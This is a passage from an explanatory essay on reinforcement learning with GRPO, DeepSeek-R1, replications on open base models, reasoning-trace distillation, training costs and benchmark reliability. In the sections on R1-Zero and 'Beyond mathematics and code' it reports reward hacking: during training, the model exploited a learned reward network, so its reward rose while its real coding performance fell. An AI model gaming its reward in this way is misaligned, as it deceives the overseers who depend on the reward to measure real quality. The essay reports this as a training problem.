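$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}\Big]$$

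averaged over many questions. Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that wrote it. The last term is a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose the question is how many divisors 360 has, and the model answers 24, 18, 24, 12, 20, 16, 30 and 18. The correct number is 24, so two answers get a reward of 1 and six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The same calculation for other groups of eight gives:

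| Right answers out of eight | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in the group |

A rare success therefore counts for a lot, and so does a rare failure.

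When an update begins, the old and new weights are the same and every ratio ρᵢ is 1. Leaving aside the penalty, the weights then move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$$

where π(oᵢ | q) is the probability the model gives to answer oᵢ. Pretraining also works by raising the log-probability of text. The difference is that the text now comes from the model itself, and each answer has a weight that can be negative. Most implementations give every token in an answer the same advantage, so a sound first step in a wrong solution gets the same downward push as the mistake that ruined it. Over many groups, steps that tend to lead to right answers should come out ahead.

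The clip limits how much one round of training can change an answer's probability. With ε at 0.2, a correct answer with an advantage of 1.73 contributes at most 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08, so raising its probability by more than 20% adds nothing. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, which almost removes the limit. Guo and colleagues found that a low value removed the learning signal from many tokens, while a high one could make training unstable.

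GRPO needs less hardware than proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method it simplifies. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model being trained, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a developer with few chips the considerable memory and computation needed to hold and train a second large model.

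### Why the base must already succeed sometimes

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The developer has used compute to generate eight rollouts from which the model learns nothing about the question.

If the model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is

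$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

DeepSeek used groups of 16. A question that the model solves 10% of the time produces a mixed group 81% of the time. At 1% the figure falls to 15%, and at one success in 10,000 it is 0.16%, or one useful group for about every 10,000 rollouts. Each of those rollouts may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Reinforcement learning of this kind can make a model reliable at what it does occasionally, but it cannot start from nothing. (Whether it ever produces new abilities is disputed.)

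A base model's occasional successes come from pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo et al., 2025, longer preprint) acknowledges that V3's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and hence many written-out solutions. DeepSeek says this exposure enabled the base model to produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. Some web pages in the data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek denies including them on purpose.

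Two base models can also respond very differently to the same training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), reports that base models improve with reinforcement learning if they already have the habits of checking results, abandoning failed approaches, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the answer. Models without these habits gain little from the same training. The finding comes from Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues at Stanford, who compared a small Qwen model with a Llama model of the same size on an arithmetic puzzle. The Llama model caught up when they first fine-tuned it on examples of these habits, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. This extra step takes fairly little compute.

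The number of FLOPs a developer saves by using an open base model does not show how well that model will respond to reinforcement learning, so the developer has to try it.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek trained two models from V3's base model. It trained the first, R1-Zero, with GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning beforehand. DeepSeek used a short prompt to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for following this format. In mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and in competition programming, it ran the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge these tasks, because a model in large-scale training can learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

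Each training step covered 32 questions with 16 answers each, so the 10,400-step run produced about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek limited each answer to 32,768 tokens at first and doubled the limit after step 8,200.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the run. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. On MATH, the gains were largest on hard problems. Accuracy at the top level of difficulty rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the three easiest levels reached 90% to 95% early and stayed there.

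The answers also grew longer over the run, and words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. The use of "wait" rose suddenly after step 8,000, close to when DeepSeek doubled the length limit. Guo and colleagues call this rise an "aha moment" and treat it as a sign that the model had developed its own way of reasoning. But DeepSeek says the new limit caused a jump in both score and length, so some of the change may reflect the higher limit.

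R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 from the same base in four stages. Fine-tuning on a few thousand conversational examples made the model more readable, but it scored only 59.0% on AIME. A round of GRPO, with an extra reward for staying in one language, raised this to 74.0%. In the third stage, DeepSeek fine-tuned on about 600,000 correct solutions the model had generated and 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and factual questions. A second round of reinforcement learning, which covered general requests as well as reasoning, brought the score to 79.8%.

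The next table compares both models with DeepSeek-V3 after its ordinary post-training and with the December 2024 version of o1. The figures for o1 come from OpenAI's reports because DeepSeek had difficulty accessing the model from mainland China.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces (competition programming, rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
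| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 | not reported |

In January 2025, R1 was near-frontier on AIME, where it scored 0.6 points more than o1, but it was 8 points behind o1 on Aider-Polyglot and 17 behind on SimpleQA. On SWE-bench Verified it did about as well as o1, but so did Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from October 2024, with 50.8. R1 improved most over V3 in the areas where DeepSeek had applied most of the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because running the checks for each attempt took too long, and R1 scored only 7 points more than V3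 on SWE-bench Verified.

### What R1 cost

DeepSeek did not report R1's cost in the January 2025 preprint. It published the figures in September, in the supplement to the Nature paper, and this was the first time it had disclosed them, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, as it had for V3.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
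|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total for the R1 models | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 base, for comparison | 2,783,000 | $5.6 million |

The reasoning training took 5.3% as many chip-hours as training the base. Someone who downloaded V3's base and repeated DeepSeek's recipe at the same efficiency would pay $294,000 instead of $5.9 million for both stages, which makes R1 a strong example of the pretraining subsidy. The R1-Zero run used 512 chips for just over eight days. With 128 chips it would take about 33 days, if the chips' memory could hold the model's 671 billion parameters and the extra data that training needs.

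The $294,000 excludes the cost of the base model, V3, so the many news reports that presented it as the cost of building R1 were wrong. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* cites outside estimates for V3 that range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. DeepSeek's own figure of $5.6 million for V3 covers only the final training run.

The figure also excludes some of the work on R1 itself. The table omits DeepSeek's first trials of the method, which used A100 chips and a model of 30 billion parameters. It also omits failed runs, salaries and the cost of the human annotators who checked some of the reasoning examples. The reward models used to score general answers have no separate entry. DeepSeek trained them on 66,000 pairs of responses for helpfulness and 106,000 labelled responses for safety.

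### Replications on other developers' weights

DeepSeek made R1's base model, V3, and knew exactly what had gone into it, so R1 alone does not show what a developer can do with another company's base. DeepSeek also ran the same kind of training on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, with the same group size and number of questions per step. That model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. The two bases took nearly equal compute to pretrain, so pretraining compute is a poor guide to the result. V3's much larger total size may explain much of the difference.

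Other groups then tried to reproduce the result. Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released TinyZero, a demonstration on very small models, in January 2025. DeepScaleR, also from Berkeley, followed in February. Open-Reasoner-Zero, from the Chinese developer StepFun and Tsinghua University, and DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua, came out in March. More recently, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues at the American software company ServiceNow published *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026).

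| Project | Starting weights | Training data | Reported compute | Result | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5 base, 3 billion parameters | Arithmetic puzzles | Under $30 | Learned to search and check its work on the puzzles | No closed model |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, **already distilled from R1** | About 40,000 mathematics problems | 3,800 A100-hours, about $4,500 | AIME 2024: 28.8% to 43.1% | OpenAI's o1-preview, 40.0% |
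| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B base | 129,000 mathematics problems | A tenth of the steps in DeepSeek's Qwen run | AIME 2024: 48.1% | DeepSeek's Qwen run, 47.0%; no closed model |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B base | 17,000 mathematics problems | Half the steps in DeepSeek's Qwen run | AIME 2024: 50.0% | DeepSeek's Qwen run, 47.0%; no closed model |
| Apriel-Reasoner | Apriel-1.5, 15 billion parameters, **already fine-tuned on reasoning traces** | About 264,000 tasks in five fields | 64 H100s for about 36 hours | AIME 2025: 73.3% to 78.3% | Three open-weight models; no closed model |

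DeepScaleR is the only one of the five with a closed model as its main comparison. With 1.5 billion parameters and a $4,500 budget, it outscored o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on AIME 2024. But its starting model had already learned to reason from R1's traces, and that training accounts for much of the final score. The $4,500 paid only for the last stage of training, which built on Qwen's pretraining, V3's pretraining and R1's reinforcement learning.

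TinyZero, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO started from true base models, or at least from checkpoints Alibaba released as base models. TinyZero also illustrates the need for some initial success. When Pan and colleagues tried models of different sizes, the half-billion-parameter model only guessed, while those with 1.5 billion or more parameters learned to search for a solution and correct themselves.

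Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO rather than GRPO and did about as well as DeepSeek's run, so the choice between the two algorithms seems to matter little for the score. The details of the training matter more. The DAPO team's first attempt, with ordinary GRPO, reached only 30% on AIME 2024 from the same base. A series of changes raised that to 50%. The last change, which added 8 points, was to discard groups of answers that were all right or all wrong and sample more questions until the batch was full. An inexperienced developer could easily have stopped at 30% and concluded that the base model was no good.

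Discarding useless groups doesn't recover the chip time spent producing them. Two papers from 2026 present methods meant to produce fewer of them. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a project at ByteDance and Renmin University, started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained. Chen and colleagues trained one copy to break a hard problem into simpler questions. A second copy received these questions as hints on problems where its average reward was low, then learned to produce the successful solutions without the hints. Both copies started from the same weights, so the method needs no stronger teacher. The paper reports that the method beat competing methods on eight mathematics tests, using 32 rollouts for each question.

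Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, address the opposite problem. As a model improves, it solves more of a fixed set of problems on every attempt and learns nothing more from them. Their program generates new puzzles during training and keeps adjusting its settings to favour puzzles that the model solves sometimes but not always. They also divide the advantage by the average absolute deviation instead of the standard deviation. In the example of eight answers, this gives a group with one success the same total weight as an evenly split group, whereas standard GRPO gives it about a third less. In tests with three model families on five kinds of task, covering puzzles, mathematics and graph problems, the method did better than training on a fixed set. The largest gap was on a dice task after long training, where the method scored 71.8 and training on a fixed set scored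 33.3. The method works only for tasks that a program can both generate and check.

Apriel-Reasoner had the broadest training of these projects. Pardinas and colleagues used public data covering mathematics, programming, logic puzzles, instruction-following and calls to external software. They started from Apriel-1.5, which ServiceNow built by adding layers to Pixtral-12B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, then continuing its pretraining and fine-tuning it on reasoning traces. They chose Apriel-1.5 because it had never been through reinforcement learning, which makes the effect of adding some easier to see. They trained it with a variant of GRPO that calculates one probability ratio for a whole answer instead of one for each token.

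The 36 hours on 64 chips come to about 2,300 chip-hours, or $4,600 at $2 per chip-hour. This covers training up to the checkpoint the researchers selected, so the published recipe is cheap to repeat. Finding it cost a good deal more, because they also trained past that checkpoint, trained a second time with a different random seed, and tried five learning rates, three limits on answer length and six ways of mixing the five fields. If each of the six mixtures had run for 36 hours, that comparison alone would have taken about 13,800 chip-hours.

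This training raised the model's score by 5.0 points on AIME 2025 and 9.4 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The gains were only about one point each on GPQA and on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. The model's answers also became 30% to 50% shorter, which makes it much cheaper to run. For a company that serves many users on few chips, the saving may be worth more than the extra accuracy.

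### How far to trust the scores

AIME has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points. The results for DeepSeek's Qwen run (47.0%), Open-Reasoner-Zero (48.1%) and DAPO (50.0%) therefore differ by less than one problem. They are good evidence that three teams could bring the same base model to about the same level, but they show very little about whose method is best.

A model's score depends partly on which problems the test happens to include. If a model has a 78% chance of solving each AIME-like problem and tries 30 of them once, the standard error of its score is √(0.78 × 0.22/30), or about 7.6 points. The score also varies because the model generates its answers with some randomness. Developers can reduce that variation by averaging over many answers to each problem, as DeepSeek did with 64 answers per AIME problem. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025),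 Andreas Hochlehnert and colleagues tested a range of small reasoning models and found that single-run scores on small tests such as AIME had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between random seeds. When they tested several published models under the same conditions, most of the gains from reinforcement learning on already distilled models were modest or disappeared, though DeepScaleR was an exception.

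Training itself also varies from run to run, and this is harder to measure because each repetition takes as much compute as the first. DeepSeek reports one run of R1-Zero. Pardinas and colleagues trained with two seeds and generated ten sets of answers from each, 600 answers in all, and still found a standard deviation of 2.8 points on AIME 2025. They say their 2.3-point lead over Nemotron-Cascade, an open-weight model from Nvidia, is not statistically decisive. They give no standard deviation for their starting model, so the size of the 5.0-point gain is uncertain too. A small change in the recipe reversed the gain. With the same data and algorithm but a fixed penalty for long answers, the model scored 71.7%, slightly worse than before training.

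Weak baselines can make gains look larger than they are. R1-Zero's starting score of 15.6% came from a raw base model, which may fail because it doesn't finish its answer or doesn't put it where the checking program looks. The same base scored 39.2% after ordinary post-training. Measured from that score, reasoning training added about 40 points rather than 62, which is still a large improvement. In papers that claim gains of a few points, the baseline can determine whether there is any gain at all. Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and Ameya Prabhu examined several such papers in 2025 and found that they reported lower starting scores for Qwen models than Alibaba or independent testers had measured. In some cases, the difference was large enough to account for the whole improvement.

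Test questions may also have been in the pretraining data. V3's data runs to July 2024, several months after that year's AIME. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten consecutive words with a test question or its solution, but acknowledges that this would miss paraphrases. A developer using someone else's base model usually cannot run even this check. China's 2024 national high-school olympiad, held after the cutoff, offers some reassurance about R1. V3 scored 43.2% on it, R1 78.8% and R1-Zero 88.1%, so memorised answers cannot explain most of the gain.

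### Beyond mathematics and code

Good results in mathematics and programming do not establish general ability. R1-Zero is the clearest example, scoring far better than V3 on AIME but far worse at following instructions. R1 recovered most of that loss, largely through fine-tuning on other kinds of data and a second round of training with different rewards. Some of the benefit carried over to other fields. R1 scored 82.5% to V3's 73.3% on FRAMES, which tests question answering on long documents, and 12 points higher than V3 on GPQA. DeepSeek attributes most of the improvement on broad knowledge tests to more accurate answers to science and mathematics questions.

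Tests can't check work such as writing or giving advice. To reward R1 for helpfulness, DeepSeek used a neural network trained on preferences between answers, and found that the model learned to exploit it. In one experiment, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. DeepSeek therefore limited this kind of reward to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second round. Guo and colleagues describe large-scale reinforcement learning without a reliable check as an open problem. A borrower that wants a better legal or medical model thus needs a reliable way to grade its answers, which more chips will not provide.

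### Against the closed models of late 2026

The closed models in these comparisons are old. R1 matched a version of o1 from December 2024, and DeepScaleR outperformed one from September 2024. None of the projects described here has compared its model with a closed model from late 2026.

AIME gives only a rough idea of the distance. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a score of 94.6% on AIME 2025 without tools. Apriel-Reasoner, published in 2026, scored 78.3% on the same problems, 16 points lower, though it is a small model designed for efficiency rather than the highest score. The best closed models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than GPT-5, but AIME can't show much of that improvement because GPT-5 was already only about 5 points from a perfect score. A borrower could now match a closed model on AIME and still be far behind it on harder mathematics or long software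 projects.

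## Training on the reasoning of a stronger model

In reinforcement learning, a developer pays for a model's failed attempts as well as its successful ones. If another model already reasons well, the developer can spend less by collecting that model's reasoning traces on a set of problems, filtering them, and fine-tuning an open base model on those that remain. This is a form of distillation, with the stronger model as the teacher and the model in training as the student. Developers made many of the open reasoning models of 2025 this way, sometimes for a few dollars of chip time. That figure excludes the much larger sums that other developers had already spent to pretrain the base and to train the teacher.

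### The steps in s1

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest working version of the method. They gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources, most of them competition mathematics. They sent each question to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which showed its full reasoning at the time, and saved the trace and the answer.

They then cut this collection to 1,000 examples. Removing failed requests and badly formatted questions left 51,581. Next, two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, attempted every question, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the attempts. Dropping every question that either model solved left 24,496. Muennighoff and colleagues had already picked 384 of the final 1,000 from sources they trusted, and they drew the rest at random from the remaining questions, across 50 fields, favouring questions with long traces. They did not require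 the teacher's answers to be right, because they wanted examples of the reasoning process. Their grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct.

The last step was supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained. If x is a question, r the teacher's trace and y its answer, training minimises

$$-\sum_{(x,\,r,\,y)} \log \pi_\theta(r, y \mid x)$$

over all the examples, an objective that *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) also gives for this kind of training. This is the same penalty as in pretraining, applied only to the trace and the answer. Each token of the trace provides its own correction, whereas GRPO usually spreads one reward over a whole answer. The student can also learn from problems it never solves. Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately kept questions that both Qwen models had failed, many of which would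 have been of no use to GRPO.

Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost $14 at $2 per chip-hour. The 1,000 examples contain 4.7 million tokens, and the model went through them five times. That is 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs by the 6ND formula. Alibaba used about 770,000 times as much compute to pretrain the base model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
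|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 after fine-tuning | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the teacher | 60.0 | not tested | not tested |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

Budget forcing needs no training. When the model produces the marker that ends its reasoning, the program replaces the marker with the word "Wait", so the model keeps reasoning and may find a mistake. With budget forcing, s1 solved two more of the 30 AIME problems and beat o1-preview on both mathematics tests, but it scored 14 points lower than o1-preview on GPQA, which needs more scientific knowledge.

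The choice of examples seems to matter. Training on a random 1,000 gave 36.7% on AIME. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, one problem better than the selected 1,000 without "Wait", but took 394 chip-hours instead of seven. The 95% interval for that difference in score runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so 30 problems are too few to show which set is better.

The choice of teacher matters too. A week after releasing s1, the team used R1 to generate new traces for the same 1,000 questions. The student's score on AIME 2025, measured without budget forcing, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Traces from Claude 3.7 worked less well than R1's.

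### Other teachers, students and datasets

Sky-T1, from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, came out a few weeks before s1. LIMO, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, followed in February 2025 with even fewer examples, some with solutions written by people. By then DeepSeek had released six models distilled from R1. Guha, Marten and colleagues describe OpenThoughts, an academic project that publishes its training data, in *OpenThoughts* (2025). Microsoft and Nvidia also used the method on open weights, as described in the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) and *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), respectively.

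| Model | Starting weights | Teacher | Examples | Compute | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B-Preview, from Alibaba | 17,000 | About 150 H100-hours, $450 | 43.3 |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 7 H100-hours | 50.0 (56.7 with budget forcing) |
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Several, including R1 | 817 | Not given | 56.3 |
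| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B base | R1, before its final stages | 800,000 | About 1,400 to 2,000 chip-hours, estimated below | 72.6 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | QwQ-32B, from Alibaba | 1.2 million | Over 1,000 trial runs, plus the final run | 69.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | OpenAI's o3-mini | 1.4 million | About 1,900 H100-hours | 75.3 |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Llama 3.1 405B, cut to 253 billion parameters | R1 | About 33 million in the dataset for the whole model family | 140,000 H100-hours for reinforcement learning alone | 80.8 |

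The scores come from different test set-ups, and even a single model's scores can vary. Muennighoff and colleagues list R1-Distill-Qwen-32B at 72.6% on AIME 2024 in one table and 58.3% in another.

DeepSeek's six models are the best evidence that good traces do not make up for a weak base, because all six learned from the same 800,000 examples. By DeepSeek's figures, the smallest Qwen student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, and the 32-billion-parameter one scored 72.6%. A Llama student with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0%, slightly below the Qwen student less than half its size.

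For OpenThoughts, Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to find out which data work best. Stronger models were not always better teachers. QwQ-32B, for example, taught better than R1 despite scoring lower on the tests. Collecting 16 answers to each question instead of one helped considerably, because it enlarged the dataset. This seems to conflict with s1, where 59 times as much data made little difference. However, the student in OpenThoughts was much smaller, and s1's extra questions included many that its student could already answer.

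OpenThinker3-7B beat DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model by an average of 12.4 points across 12 tests. Part of that lead depends on whose scores for DeepSeek's model are used. Guha and colleagues measured DeepSeek's model at 33.2% on GPQA Diamond, but DeepSeek reports 49.1%. With DeepSeek's figure, OpenThinker3-7B's lead on that test falls from 20.5 points to less than five.

### Distillation against direct reinforcement learning

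DeepSeek compared direct reinforcement learning with distillation on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the distilled version scored 72.6%. The distilled version also led by 62.1% to 55.0% on GPQA Diamond and by 57.2% to 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained directly by reinforcement learning may need enormous compute and still not match a distilled model.

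Training the student by distillation also took less compute than training it by reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a fine-tuning set of 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens. The student went through it two or three times, which takes 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The reinforcement learning ran for about 10,000 steps of 512 answers each. If those answers were as long on average as the fine-tuning examples, generating them and training on them took about 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, roughly three to four times as much. The difference in chip time was probably larger, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training on it.

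One run does not establish the limit of direct reinforcement learning on a base of this size. DAPO later reached 50.0% from the same base. In March 2025 Alibaba reported 79.5% for QwQ-32B, which it had trained with reinforcement learning. Alibaba did not describe the starting checkpoint in detail, so that result is not a clean comparison either.

The comparison also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. A developer can distil with little compute only after someone has trained a model worth copying, whether by reinforcement learning or some other method.

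### What a distilled model really costs

Sky-T1's developers advertised a budget of $450, and news reports put the cost of s1 at under $50. Both figures are reasonable for the final training run, but they are a poor guide to what it takes to produce such a model.

For s1, Google's chips first generated about 213 million tokens of reasoning, nearly all of which the team discarded. Claude graded about 100,000 attempts by the two Qwen models. The single comparison run on all 59,000 examples took 56 times as long as the run behind the headline result. Each OpenThoughts experiment used 31,600 examples, so 1,000 experiments used about 26 times as many examples as the final dataset contains.

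The larger omission is the cost of the inherited training. We can't calculate this fully for s1 because Google has not disclosed what Gemini cost, but we can for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The table prices everything at $2 per chip-hour and assumes that the Qwen base training and the fine-tuning ran at the speed per chip that DeepSeek achieved with V3.

| Part | Developer that paid | Chip-hours | Cost |
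|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the student's base, Qwen2.5-32B | Alibaba | 2.8 million | $5.7 million |
| Training the teacher's base, DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Training R1-Zero and R1 | DeepSeek | 142,000 | $284,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | DeepSeek | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Fine-tuning the student | DeepSeek | 1,400 to 2,000 | $2,700 to $4,100 |
| Total | | About 5.8 million | About $11.6 million |

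The fine-tuning accounts for about 0.03% of the total cost. Even at half the assumed speed, it would cost less than $8,200. The total includes only final runs, so adding either company's experiments would make the fine-tuning share even smaller. The total is slightly too high in one respect, because it includes R1's second round of reinforcement learning. The student did not benefit from that round, since its reasoning examples came from a checkpoint after the first.

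DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that allows distillation, so developers who train on its outputs owe nothing in return, and one teacher can serve any number of students. For a developer short of compute, an open teacher is a second subsidy, worth about as much in this account as the pretraining subsidy. Like a base, a teacher loses value with age, so a developer that depends on distillation needs a supply of new teachers as well as new bases.

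### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Fine-tuning on traces trains the student to give high probability to whatever the teacher wrote, including its mistakes. If the student learned this perfectly, it would perform like the teacher.

In principle, filtering out a teacher's wrong answers can give the student examples that are better than the teacher's usual work. Suppose a teacher solves a hard problem on 20% of attempts. If the developer collects 16 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%. In practice, Guha and colleagues tried numerous ways of checking and filtering answers, but none gave a significant improvement. s1 also succeeded with traces that were wrong almost half the time. Together, these results suggest that students learn a way of working through problems more than they learn the solutions.

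The student models tested mostly score below their teachers until they go through reinforcement learning of their own. On AIME 2024, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 7 points below R1, and Phi-4-reasoning scored 13 points below o3-mini's 88.0%. Microsoft then gave Phi-4-reasoning a short round of reinforcement learning on about 6,000 mathematics problems. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 62.9% to 78.0%, equal to o3-mini's. Its LiveCodeBench score did not improve and remained 16 points below o3-mini's.

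Llama-Nemotron Ultra outscored its teacher, R1, on some tests, including GPQA Diamond (76.0% to 71.5%). Nvidia reports that fine-tuning alone brought the model close to R1 but not beyond it. The reinforcement learning that took it past R1 used about 140,000 H100-hours, nearly as many chip-hours as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero and R1 together. Once Nvidia tried to surpass R1, it therefore saved little compute compared with R1's reasoning training.

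### What students copy badly

Imitating a stronger model had a poor reputation in 2023. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first judged the resulting models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but little of its factual accuracy, and had hardly improved on tasks that the training examples did not cover. The researchers advised open developers to build better base models instead.

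Since then, students have begun learning from long written-out reasoning rather than short answers, and they start from much stronger bases. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the stronger base matters most. In their view, pretraining on trillions of tokens has already exposed the base to a great deal of reasoning, and the 1,000 examples only activate an ability it already has. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats this interpretation. The interpretation fits the spread among DeepSeek's six students, though that spread would also appear if larger models learned more from each example. Automatic checks have also replaced raters' impressions, so a student can't do well on AIME by sounding like its teacher.

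The warning about tasks outside the training data still holds, since traces of competition mathematics do not teach a model to operate software. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) tested earlier students on agentic work, in which a model uses software over many steps. Over nine tests, OpenThinker3-7B averaged 0.6% and DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model 0.5%. Several 32-billion-parameter models trained for this work averaged between 20% and 35%. Size explains some of that gap, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a software agent also did better, at 3.0%.

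*Beyond the Answer* (2026) points out that even a correct, detailed trace can be hard to learn from, because it may take a form the student struggles with. In its method, a second model rewrites the student's own drafts that reached the right answer. For four students from two model families, training on the rewritten drafts worked better than training on answers alone or on the unedited drafts, in tests on questions that require evidence from several documents.

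### Hidden and disputed traces

s1 depended on Google showing Gemini's reasoning in full. OpenAI has hidden the reasoning of its o-series models since o1-preview and shown users a summary, and Google switched to summaries in 2025. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that summaries teach a student less than full traces but generally more than answers alone, and *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) also finds that a student can still learn something when the reasoning is hidden. The main effect on a developer that keeps to providers' terms is to limit its choice of teacher. It can use full traces from open-weight models such as R1 and QwQ, but the resulting student then learns from the best open model rather than the best closed one.

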